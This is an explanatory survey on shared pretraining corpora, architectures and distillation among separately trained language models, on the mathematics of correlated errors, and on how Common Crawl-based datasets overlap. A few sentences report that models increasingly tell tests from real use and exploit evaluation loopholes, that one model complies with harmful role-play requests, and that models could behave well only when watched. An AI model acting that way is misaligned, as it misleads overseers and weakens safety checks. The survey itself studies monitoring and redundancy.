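# Shared pretraining data and standard architectures among separately trained language models

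## Separate training and what it leaves shared

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and many smaller groups train their models separately, but they tend to use the same public web pages, clean them with similar software and build nearly the same kind of network. How similar does this make the finished models, and do they make mistakes on the same inputs?

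### From random numbers to a working model

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words (such as "token" and "izer") or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with a number. The model reads and writes only these numbers.

The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. Anyone who has the weights and the network's design can run the model. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the most relevant parts of the input. Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is gibberish.

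During pretraining, the training program feeds in a passage, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next batch of text. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, because they all help it predict the next token.

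Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, so it may well follow a user's question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well.

The breakdown of Olmo 3's training is public because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data and code along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Training the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, with 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. The paper estimates the cost at $2.75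 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, so the pretraining corpus was roughly 130 times larger. That ratio compares the amount of text in each stage, not how much each stage influenced the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

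The main sources of randomness in a pretraining run are the starting weights and the order of the training text. A number called the seed determines both. Repeating a run with the same code, data and seed should in principle produce the same model. Changing only the seed produces different weights throughout the network, even though the training text is the same.

### Inheriting weights, or only the recipe

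Many new models are derivatives, made by further training or editing another model's weights instead of starting from random numbers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, built one. Cursor compared several base models and picked Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights that Moonshot AI had released for others to download. Its engineers continued the pretraining on text that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

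Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, reports that the legal AI company Harvey built its Tenet model on the newer Kimi K3. Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that two more companies, Cognition and Cosine, also started their software-engineering models from Kimi models. A customer who buys coding help from Cursor, Cognition and Cosine to avoid depending on one supplier is still using models that all descend from Moonshot's.

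Inkling, which the laboratory Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has a different kind of link to Kimi. Thinking Machines pretrained its own base model on 45 trillion tokens, according to Raschka in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*. But Wu points out that the design largely follows DeepSeek V3. Both models are "mixture-of-experts" networks, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Post-training began with fine-tuning on text that Kimi K2.5 and other open models had generated.

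Composer 2 contains Kimi's weights, whereas Inkling was only trained on some text that Kimi generated. Inkling counts as separately trained because its weights started from random numbers, even though part of its post-training was distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It is hard to guess from the outside how much Kimi's text influenced Inkling. Raschka notes that most of the post-training computation went into reinforcement learning, which came after the training on that text.

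*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to tell a derivative from a separately trained model using the weights, without relying on company announcements. Shuffling the units inside a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. Which unit takes on which function depends on the random initial weights, so unit 17 of one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 of another unless the models share an ancestor. The test pairs the most similar units across two models and checks whether the pairs follow the original order more closely than chance would explain.

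The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. One of these models was a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 and trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. A second version of the test also works on models with different designs. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and this version matched the layers of the smaller model to the particular layers of the larger one that they came from.

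Zhu and colleagues write a finished model as θ = A(θ⁰), where θ⁰ is the set of starting weights and A is everything else (the text, its order and the training method). They treat only θ⁰ as random. By their definition, two models with independent starting weights also have independent final weights, even if both were trained on the same corpus or one was trained on the other's outputs.

That definition is sensible for checking whether a rival copied one's weights, but it doesn't show whether two models behave differently, because it treats A as a constant. If a corpus repeated an error so often that every network trained on it learned the error, regardless of initialization, the models would all give the same wrong answer and still count as independent.

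### What goes into A

Separately trained models can have five main ingredients in common, and recent models supply an example of each.

- The corpus. *Arkios* (2026) describes an English-Nepali model trained from scratch, and its acknowledgements include OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages. The Olmo team used the same collection for the model before Olmo 3.
- The filters that decide which web pages enter the corpus. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a small program to score pages for quality, and they took two of its four sets of "good" examples from an earlier public project called DCLM.
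- The tokenizer. Olmo 3 uses one that its makers derived from OpenAI's cl100k.
- The network design, as with Inkling and DeepSeek V3.
- Post-training data. Any two laboratories that fine-tune on text from Kimi K2.5 have a teacher in common.

Arkios's makers wrote their own training code, gathered some Nepali text privately and used a tokenizer suited to the Devanagari script. They still credit two widely available web corpora, FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb-2, along with OpenWebMath. A small team has little choice but to use existing corpora, because it can't assemble trillions of words alone.

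The Olmo team built new tools for removing duplicates and added a large new collection of academic PDFs, but it still describes its pretraining mix as largely the same types of sources that other open recipes use. The overlap is harder to establish for the leading commercial models because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how most frontier models are developed.

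### Why people want models that differ

Researchers often have one model grade another's answers, and they pick a separate model because models tend to favour their own output, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Safety work also uses separate models as checks. On Inkling's public information page, Thinking Machines says the model sometimes complies with harmful requests when a user frames them as role-play, and suggests surrounding it with moderation tools such as Meta's Llama Guard. This layering is called defence in depth. But a second layer helps only on inputs where the first fails and the second does not. If a grader makes the same error as the model it grades, it will mark the wrong answer correct, and whoever reads the score will become more confident in that answer.

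People also count on rival models not to fail together. If one employer's software misjudges an applicant, the applicant can try elsewhere, provided that the next employer's software doesn't make the same mistake. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) is the standard statement of this concern. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out the harvest in a region that grows only one crop.

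They proved that, without any such disaster, a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by all using the same algorithm, even when that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one of them alone.

Separately trained models are not a monoculture under the strict definition. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) widened the term to cover systems that are merely similar because their makers built them from the same components, such as training data. It also hypothesized that such systems will tend to fail the same people. Separately trained language models fit this wider sense, but the hypothesis is empirical and could turn out false, or true only of some components.

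Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against relying on the analogy with farming as an argument. They find that a variety of algorithms gives a group better information than a single one, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the others. Replacing a strong model with a weak one to gain variety may therefore be a net loss.

The highest-stakes hope is that separately trained models could guard against misaligned ones, meaning models that pursue something other than what their developers intended. If one laboratory's model had learned to behave well only when tested, another laboratory's model might notice and report it, or at least not join in. The worry about such behavior has some basis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find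 loopholes in evaluations. Whether models from different developers share such a fault is much harder to measure than whether they miss the same exam questions. Kim and colleagues, for instance, compared models on multiple-choice questions and résumé ratings. Two models could disagree often on tasks like those and still share the fault, or agree often without sharing it.

### Two simple answers

Training another model, or buying one from another company, may not provide an independent second opinion. Many prediction tasks have a great many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses under the name "Rashomon effect". Two models can therefore both be accurate without making the same mistakes. But training may not find these different solutions, because the same procedure on the same text could produce similar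 models every time.

Training on the same text pushes separately trained language models toward similar predictions on that text, but it doesn't make them copies of each other. Pretraining penalizes a network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a body of text, this penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each token follows in that text. Two networks that both come close to this minimum must therefore make similar predictions on the text, whatever their starting weights. Real networks fall short of the minimum, though, possibly in different ways, and the corpus doesn't determine what a model should do with an input unlike anything in it. Post-training then changes each model further.

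Each answer makes a testable prediction. If a new run is enough for independence, two models that differ only in their seed should miss the same questions no more often than chance would produce given their separate error rates. If only the text matters, changing the seed or the network design should leave a model's answers almost unchanged, as long as the corpus stays the same. Kim and colleagues found enough agreement between the errors of released models to cast doubt on the first answer, but released models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the seed or the corpus. Isolating either effect requires at least two pretraining runs with one thing changed between them. At Olmo 3's prices, repeating the 32-billion-weight run with only the seed changed would cost another couple of million dollars, which is a good reason to run such experiments on much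 smaller models.

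## How correlated failures reduce the value of several models

Suppose two models each give a wrong answer on 5% of inputs, and a company uses the second to check the first. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of inputs, or one in 400. If the second model fails on the same inputs as the first, both fail on one in 20, and the check catches none of the first model's errors. Most real pairs are somewhere between these two cases.

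### Two models failing together

Write 1 for each input on which a model fails and 0 for each input it gets right. Error correlation, ρ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two models' lists of ones and zeros. Statisticians call it the phi coefficient when the lists contain only these two values. If both models have failure rate p, each list has variance p(1−p), so the covariance between the lists is ρp(1−p), and

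P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that the probability of any two known programs both failing is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures. The product alone is the probability if the failures are independent.

If each model fails on 5% of inputs (p = 0.05) and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both fail on about 2.6% of inputs, roughly ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Dividing that rate by p gives the chance that a second model, used as a checker, fails on an input the first model got wrong. This chance is about 53%, even though the checker is right on 95% of inputs overall.

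Correlation matters more as failures get rarer. If two models each fail on one in a thousand inputs, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures raises the rate at which both fail on the same input from one in a million to about one in ten thousand.

When two models have different failure rates, ρ can't reach 1, because the more accurate model has too few failures to match the other's. A model that fails on 5% of inputs and one that fails on 20% have a correlation of at most 0.46, even if the weaker model fails everywhere the stronger one does. So the weaker model can be useless as a check on the stronger one even when ρ is moderate.

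### The effective number of models

If n models have the same failure rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their errors has a variance (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n times that of a single model. For independent models the factor would be 1/n. Asking how many independent models would give the same variance leads to

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Five models at ρ = 0.75 count as 5/4 = 1.25 independent models. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 1.33 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965) and applies it to nine language models, which count as about two.

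The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated. To check this assumption, Kohli also calculated the effective number from the largest eigenvalue of the full table of pairwise correlations, and got nearly the same answer. A more serious limitation is that the formula describes the variance of an average, whereas people who combine models often take a majority vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate the vote will be.

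Groups of models with the same effective number can have very different majority error rates. If three models each fail on 5% of inputs, with ρ = 0.5 for every pair, the effective number is 1.5 and each pair fails together on 2.6% of inputs. If those inputs are the same for all three pairs, the majority is wrong 2.6% of the time. If the pairs fail together on almost entirely different inputs, the majority is wrong 7.4% of the time, which is worse than using one model alone. Hossain and colleagues report a related effect in which errors are concentrated in a subgroup of the models, and the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

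### Measuring similarity

When two models are accurate, how often they give the same answer is a misleading measure of how correlated their failures are, because they agree whenever both are right. The table shows two hypothetical pairs of models whose errors are unrelated, on questions with four answer choices.

| Measure | Both models 60% accurate | Both models 95% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
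| Raw agreement | 41% | 90% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues count only the questions that both models in a pair miss, and measure how often they give the same wrong answer. A question with k choices has k−1 wrong ones, so two models picking among them at random would match with probability 1/(k−1), which is a third for four choices and a ninth for ten. One of their two question sets mixes questions with three to ten choices, and the probability of a chance match averages 0.127 across that set.

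This baseline is too low for real questions, which often include a tempting wrong answer. If one of three wrong answers accounts for 70% of all errors and the others for 15% each, two unrelated models will give the same wrong answer on 53.5% of the questions they both miss. Agreement above 1/(k−1) is evidence that models make the same errors, but the cause may be the questions rather than the models' training.

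Error correlation (ρ) is different from how often two models agree when both are wrong. Two models could miss the same questions but choose different wrong answers, which would give a high ρ and only chance-level agreement. These failures are easier to detect than shared wrong answers, because someone comparing the outputs can see that they differ.

Another measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects agreement for chance. When applied to lists of failures, it equals ρ if the two models fail at the same rate. Kohli prefers ρ because kappa also reflects how common the errors are. Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a different measure. According to Kim and colleagues, it adjusts for accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities each model gave to all the choices.

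### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all of them and uses the majority output. Airbus ran two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 and compared their outputs. The technique should be very reliable if separately written programs fail independently.

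Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference books but not each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

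Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their separate failure rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Students at both universities contributed to the common faults. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already cleaned up after an earlier experiment. One of their hypotheses was that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different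 programmers to the same faults.

The result was not a good reason to reject the technique entirely, though many people, particularly in the United States, took it as one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in the same data, groups of three programs taking a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some individual programs.

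*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used the original specification, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

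Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting did little about the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times. The experiment also can't show how similar separately trained models are, because the same model often wrote programs in two or three languages.

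### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. They imagined a large population of programs that people might write for one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. The average difficulty over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program.

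Now draw two programs at random. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of that square over all inputs, and by the definition of variance

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Because a variance is never negative, programs drawn this way fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. One program's failure suggests that the input is hard, which makes it more likely that the other program has failed too.

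Suppose a tenth of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. Then p = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the same failure rate as in the opening example. Two programs both fail on 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 of inputs, which is ten times p². The variance of θ is 0.0225, and setting it equal to ρp(1−p) gives ρ = 0.47, even though neither program was copied from the other.

In this example, a majority vote does not reduce the failure rate. Each program is as likely to be wrong as right on a hard input, so a majority of any odd number of programs is also wrong half the time on these inputs, and the vote fails on 5% of all inputs. If θ is above 0.5 on some inputs, adding programs makes the vote worse on those inputs. Adding programs helps more when one correct program is enough, as when any of several monitors can raise an alarm. Five monitors would all miss only 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.3%, of inputs, though more monitors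 also bring more false alarms.

Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a milder case, in which no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail and a typical program failed on one input in 5,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be needed to get the failure rate of a vote below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty across inputs that they assumed, 17 were needed.

### Programs made by different methods

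Eckhardt and Lee drew all of their programs from one population, but a manager could tell two teams to use different languages, algorithms or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function. If method A produces programs with difficulty θ_A(x) and method B with θ_B(x), a program from each will both fail with probability

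p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If A's programs fail only on one tenth of inputs and B's only on a different tenth, they never fail together, which is better than independence. With θ = 0.5 on each hard tenth, the joint failure rate equals the rate under independence when 1% of all inputs are hard for both, which is the overlap expected by chance. Any larger overlap makes the covariance positive.

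It is doubtful that anyone can achieve a negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation of difficulties from Knight and Leveson's data. They got a negative correlation from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues also note that a second method has to be good as well as different. If it produces much less reliable programs, a pair with one program from each method may fail together more often than two programs made by the better method.

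### Which case fits models trained on one corpus

Two pretraining runs that differ only in their seed fit Eckhardt and Lee's model almost exactly. The population is all the networks that the same corpus, design and training code could produce, and each seed draws one. Zhu and colleagues' definition of independence describes the same kind of draw. Even if the draws are independent, the models' failures should be positively correlated unless all inputs are equally hard.

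Models from different developers are closer to Littlewood and Miller's case, because each developer has its own filters, design changes and post-training. But if the developers start from the same web pages, their models probably share many hard inputs, such as questions about subjects those pages cover badly. The sensible starting assumption is a positive covariance, but a smaller one than for two models trained with the same recipe and different seeds.

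The analogy with software is limited because Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. Someone trying to get past a set of safety filters chooses the inputs and will look for ones that defeat every filter. A low average failure rate on ordinary inputs therefore gives little protection against such an attacker.

Both theories also assume that the developers work in isolation. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) object that programmers often have the same education and use the same reference books, and that a correction to the specification reaches every team. A shared corpus is a much stronger common influence than a shared textbook. We can treat a fixed corpus as part of the method, as with the two seeds above, but then its errors become part of θ and look like natural difficulty.

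Suppose that half of the corpora developers might reasonably have built contain a particular false claim, and that every model trained on one of them learns it. The probability that two models both repeat the claim is 1/4 if their corpora were chosen separately and 1/2 if they share a corpus, although neither model is individually more likely to be wrong. In general, sharing a corpus raises the joint failure rate by the variance of a model's failure probability across possible corpora, averaged over inputs. An experiment can estimate this increase by comparing pairs of models trained on the same corpus with pairs trained on different ones. Training two models on one corpus with different random seeds isn't enough to estimate it.

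Sharing data or designs can still reduce joint failures, even when it makes failures more correlated. Salako and Strigini note that correcting a specification may make every program more reliable while making the remaining failures more alike. The same could hold for a well-cleaned corpus that all developers use. Two identical models that each fail on 2% of inputs fail together on 2% of inputs, while two models that each fail on 5% with a correlation of 0.5 fail together on about 2.6%.

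## From one web crawl to many training datasets

Most open pretraining corpora begin with data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* puts the collection at over 300 billion pages. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) explains that crawling at scale takes a lot of resources and expertise, so many teams start from Common Crawl instead. How much text their corpora share depends on which pages the crawler fetches and how each team processes them.

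### How the crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl publishes a new archive roughly every month. According to its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawler collected 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains between November 6 and 19. Of these, 767.9 million (35%) were at URLs that no earlier crawl had visited. The share was 23% in Common Crawl's June 2026 archive and 28% in *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

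The web is too large to copy every month, so the crawler works from a ranked list of addresses. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, explained how the list works in reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from earlier crawls, a small scouting crawl and sitemaps, in which sites list their own pages. An address drops off the list if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months.

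Each site's quota on the list depends on its harmonic centrality. This is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other site to this one. A site with direct links from 1,000 others and two-step paths from another 10,000 would score 1,000 + 10,000/2 = 6,000.

Before a crawl, a program scores every address on the list. It starts with the page's ranking, adds a little for each day since the last fetch, adds more if the crawler has never fetched the page, and subtracts for dead links and pages that had not changed. It then takes the highest-scoring addresses from each site, up to a limit. A few pages score so high that they appear in nearly every archive.

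Every corpus made from these archives has the same gaps. A page with few links pointing to it may never enter an archive, and later filtering cannot add it. The crawler also truncates long pages. Until March 2025 it kept only the first mebibyte of each page (about a million characters of English text and page code), and it now keeps the first five.

### What comes back in each archive

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, estimated how much of the crawl is permanent. All three work for Common Crawl, and they used 51 of its archives from 2020 to 2025. Their model divides the web's domains into a core that appears in every crawl and a shell whose domains come and go. The share of one crawl's domains that reappear t crawls later is then

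κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ

where κ is the size of the core, c is the fraction of the shell that each crawl covers and α is the fraction of the shell that survives from one crawl to the next. As t grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and only the core remains. Paris and colleagues fitted κ in two ways, once from pairs of crawls and once from how quickly new domains accumulate over a run of crawls. Both gave about 0.4.

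That figure is for domains. The core of individual pages could be much smaller, because a newspaper can be in every archive with different articles each time. The same method gave a core of only 0.06 for pages in a separate archive of German academic websites, though that archive comes from a different kind of crawler and covers a different part of the web.

Measurements of how much Common Crawl's archives overlap appear to conflict. On its statistics site, Common Crawl compares the archives two at a time and finds so little identical content that the overlap is close to the 1% error of the counting method. But *CCAligned* (2019), which describes a collection of translated web pages, reports that keeping one document per address reduced 169.4 billion documents from 68 archives to 29.6 billion, so the average address had appeared nearly six times. Penedo and colleagues looked for nearly identical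 text across 96 archives, working back from the newest, and removed as much as 90% of the oldest ones.

The three results measure different things. Common Crawl's comparison covers only two archives at a time and counts only exact matches, so a new date or advertisement on a page is enough to prevent a match. *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2026) explains that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. An unchanged page is therefore unlikely to be in two archives in a row. But over several years, most of the text that survives basic filtering turns up again in some form, so two teams that use archives from different years can collect much of the same text.

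### One page through the pipeline

An invented web page about a harbour lighthouse has a navigation menu, a cookie notice, five paragraphs of history and a list of the lighthouse's 30 keepers, one name per line.

The first step is to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies each page as both raw HTML and plain text, but the plain text includes a lot of menus and other clutter. Penedo and colleagues, who built Hugging Face's FineWeb corpus, got better models when they extracted the text from the HTML themselves. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found the same when they made the DCLM corpus, but they chose a different extraction program because it ran eight times faster. Several older corpora used the ready-made plain text. The same page therefore enters different corpora as slightly different text.

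Next, a small program estimates how likely the page is to be in English. FineWeb excludes pages that scored below 0.65 and pages from a list of adult sites.

The page then has to pass fixed rules. C4, an early corpus from Google, keeps only lines that end with a punctuation mark such as a full stop. This rule deletes the menu and all 30 keepers but leaves the paragraphs. FineWeb's rules apply to whole pages, and one removes a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Once the menu and cookie notice are gone, 30 of the lighthouse page's 35 lines (86%) are that short, so FineWeb removes the entire page.

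In tests by Penedo and colleagues, C4's punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens, so they replaced it with three milder rules that together removed about 22%. C4 also discards any page that contains a curly bracket to filter out stray program code, but curly brackets are also common in programming tutorials.

Deduplication comes next. Comparing billions of pages word by word would take far too long, so most teams use a shortcut such as MinHash. Suppose page A reads "the old lighthouse opened in 1874" and page B is the same except that the year is 1875. MinHash splits each page into short overlapping pieces (pairs of words in this example) and uses a hash function to give each piece an effectively random number, which is always the same for identical pieces.

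| Piece | On page | First hash | Second hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the old | A and B | 52 | 41 |
| old lighthouse | A and B | 17 | 70 |
| lighthouse opened | A and B | 88 | 12 |
| opened in | A and B | 34 | 95 |
| in 1874 | A | 61 | 38 |
| in 1875 | B | 9 | 56 |

The program stores only the smallest number for each page. With the first hash function, this is 17 for A and 9 for B. With the second, it is 12 for both. The smallest numbers match when the lowest of all six belongs to a piece that both pages contain, which has a probability of 4/6. This fraction, the number of shared pieces divided by the number of distinct pieces, is the Jaccard similarity of the two pages. With more hash functions, the program can estimate this similarity more accurately without comparing the texts themselves.

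For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used five-word pieces and 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If the pages have similarity s, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and over 99.9% for s = 0.9.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all 96 archives together, 4 trillion tokens remained, but models trained on them were hardly better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated. To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 archive, one on the tenth that remained and the other on the removed text, which they first deduplicated within that archive. The model trained on the removed text was better. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, perhaps because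 good pages tend to stay online and be copied.

They therefore deduplicated each archive separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and the remaining rules reduced these to FineWeb's 15 trillion. A page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb dozens of times, so a model trained on the dataset will process it more often than a page the crawler caught once. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a corpus, TxT360, whose makers instead deduplicated 99 archives together and kept about 6.4 billion documents.

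Finally, most teams mix the web text with other sources. One mixture in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) is 52.2% Common Crawl text, 26.7% C4, 5.2% code from GitHub, 4.6% scientific papers from arXiv, 4.2% books, 3.8% Wikipedia and 3.3% questions and answers from Stack Exchange. C4 is also made from Common Crawl, so 79% of this mixture comes from Common Crawl. The other 21% probably differs even less between corpora, because there is only one English Wikipedia and one arXiv.

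### Borrowed rules and borrowed text

Later corpora reused both the text and the filtering rules of earlier ones.

| Corpus | Year | Tokens | What it reused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 2019 | about 160 billion | one Common Crawl archive |
| The Pile | 2020 | about 300 billion | OpenWebText, books, papers and code |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 5 trillion (600 billion public) | rules modelled on MassiveText's |
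| RedPajama | 2023 | 1 trillion | C4's text and the CCNet pipeline |
| Dolma | 2024 | 3 trillion | C4's text and rules, and parts of RedPajama |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion | rules from RefinedWeb, MassiveText and C4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion | RefinedWeb's rules |

The token counts are approximate, since they depend on the tokenizer. Published figures for C4 alone range from 154 to 175 billion.

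The Pile and RedPajama combined web text with other material. RedPajama was an attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's first Llama model. Its makers processed the web text with the pipeline from *CCNet* (2019), which removes repeated paragraphs and scores the rest with a small language model. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that the two corpora have the same longest document, an encyclopedia of the social and behavioral sciences that runs to 28 million tokens. Both corpora got it from Books3, a collection of books.

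Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains the most borrowed text. *Dolma* (2024) lists C4, academic papers, public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, and Wikipedia among its sources. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that Dolma's arXiv and Stack Exchange material came from the first RedPajama. According to *Zyda* (2024), Dolma's makers refiltered C4 with their own filters but did not remove duplicates between Dolma's components, so the same page can appear in both the C4 portion and the main web text.

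RefinedWeb influenced later datasets mostly through its filtering rules. The team behind the Falcon models built RefinedWeb entirely from Common Crawl, with rules that follow those of MassiveText, a private Google corpus. Penedo and colleagues used part of this setup as FineWeb's first filter, then tested C4's rules and kept all but the one about punctuation. Li and colleagues trained models on C4, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, found that RefinedWeb gave the best scores, and adopted its rules for DCLM. They also adapted Dolma's method of removing duplicates.

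This way of working tends to make corpora more alike. Each team tests what already exists, keeps whatever scores best and adds something of its own. The teams also use similar tests. The FineWeb and DCLM teams, for example, both used MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, three common sets of multiple-choice questions. If a rule wrongly excludes a kind of page without lowering scores on those tests, nobody has much reason to notice, and the next team will probably keep the rule.

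Li and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (2024) among the projects that built on DCLM's benchmark or methods. The second version of RedPajama covers 84 archives with about 30 trillion tokens. Instead of filtering the pages, its developers attached more than 40 quality measurements to them so that users could do the filtering. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) lists FineWeb2, the 2025 successor to FineWeb, as an adaptation of the FineWeb pipeline to every language. Olmo 3's corpus is the third generation of Dolma.

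Others have also used FineWeb as source data. *UltraX* (2026), which presents a method for editing training text, sampled five web corpora, three of which were FineWeb, Ultra-FineWeb and FineWeb-ProX-Doc.

### How much the finished corpora overlap

Two corpora can contain the same pages, different pages from the same sites, or the same kind of text from different sites. Most measurements of overlap are of shared pages, and the results vary greatly depending on what counts as a match.

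Elazar and colleagues compared ten corpora by looking for documents with exactly the same text. Half of the distinct documents in RedPajama were also in C4. Including all of C4 would produce about this much overlap, since its 365 million documents would make up 53% of RedPajama's roughly 690 million distinct texts. Half of OpenWebText was also in The Pile, which uses it as a source.

Exact matches between corpora were rare unless one had been copied into the other, partly because of formatting differences. Elazar and colleagues found no identical documents between a collection of academic papers and a cleaned version of it. They also compared C4 with mC4-en, the English part of its multilingual successor, and with OSCAR, a separate corpus from Common Crawl. The three shared 6.8 million URLs but only 12,854 identical texts. The gap may come partly from pages that changed between crawls and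 partly from differences in extraction and cleaning. The shared URLs were less than 2% of C4, which came from a single archive.

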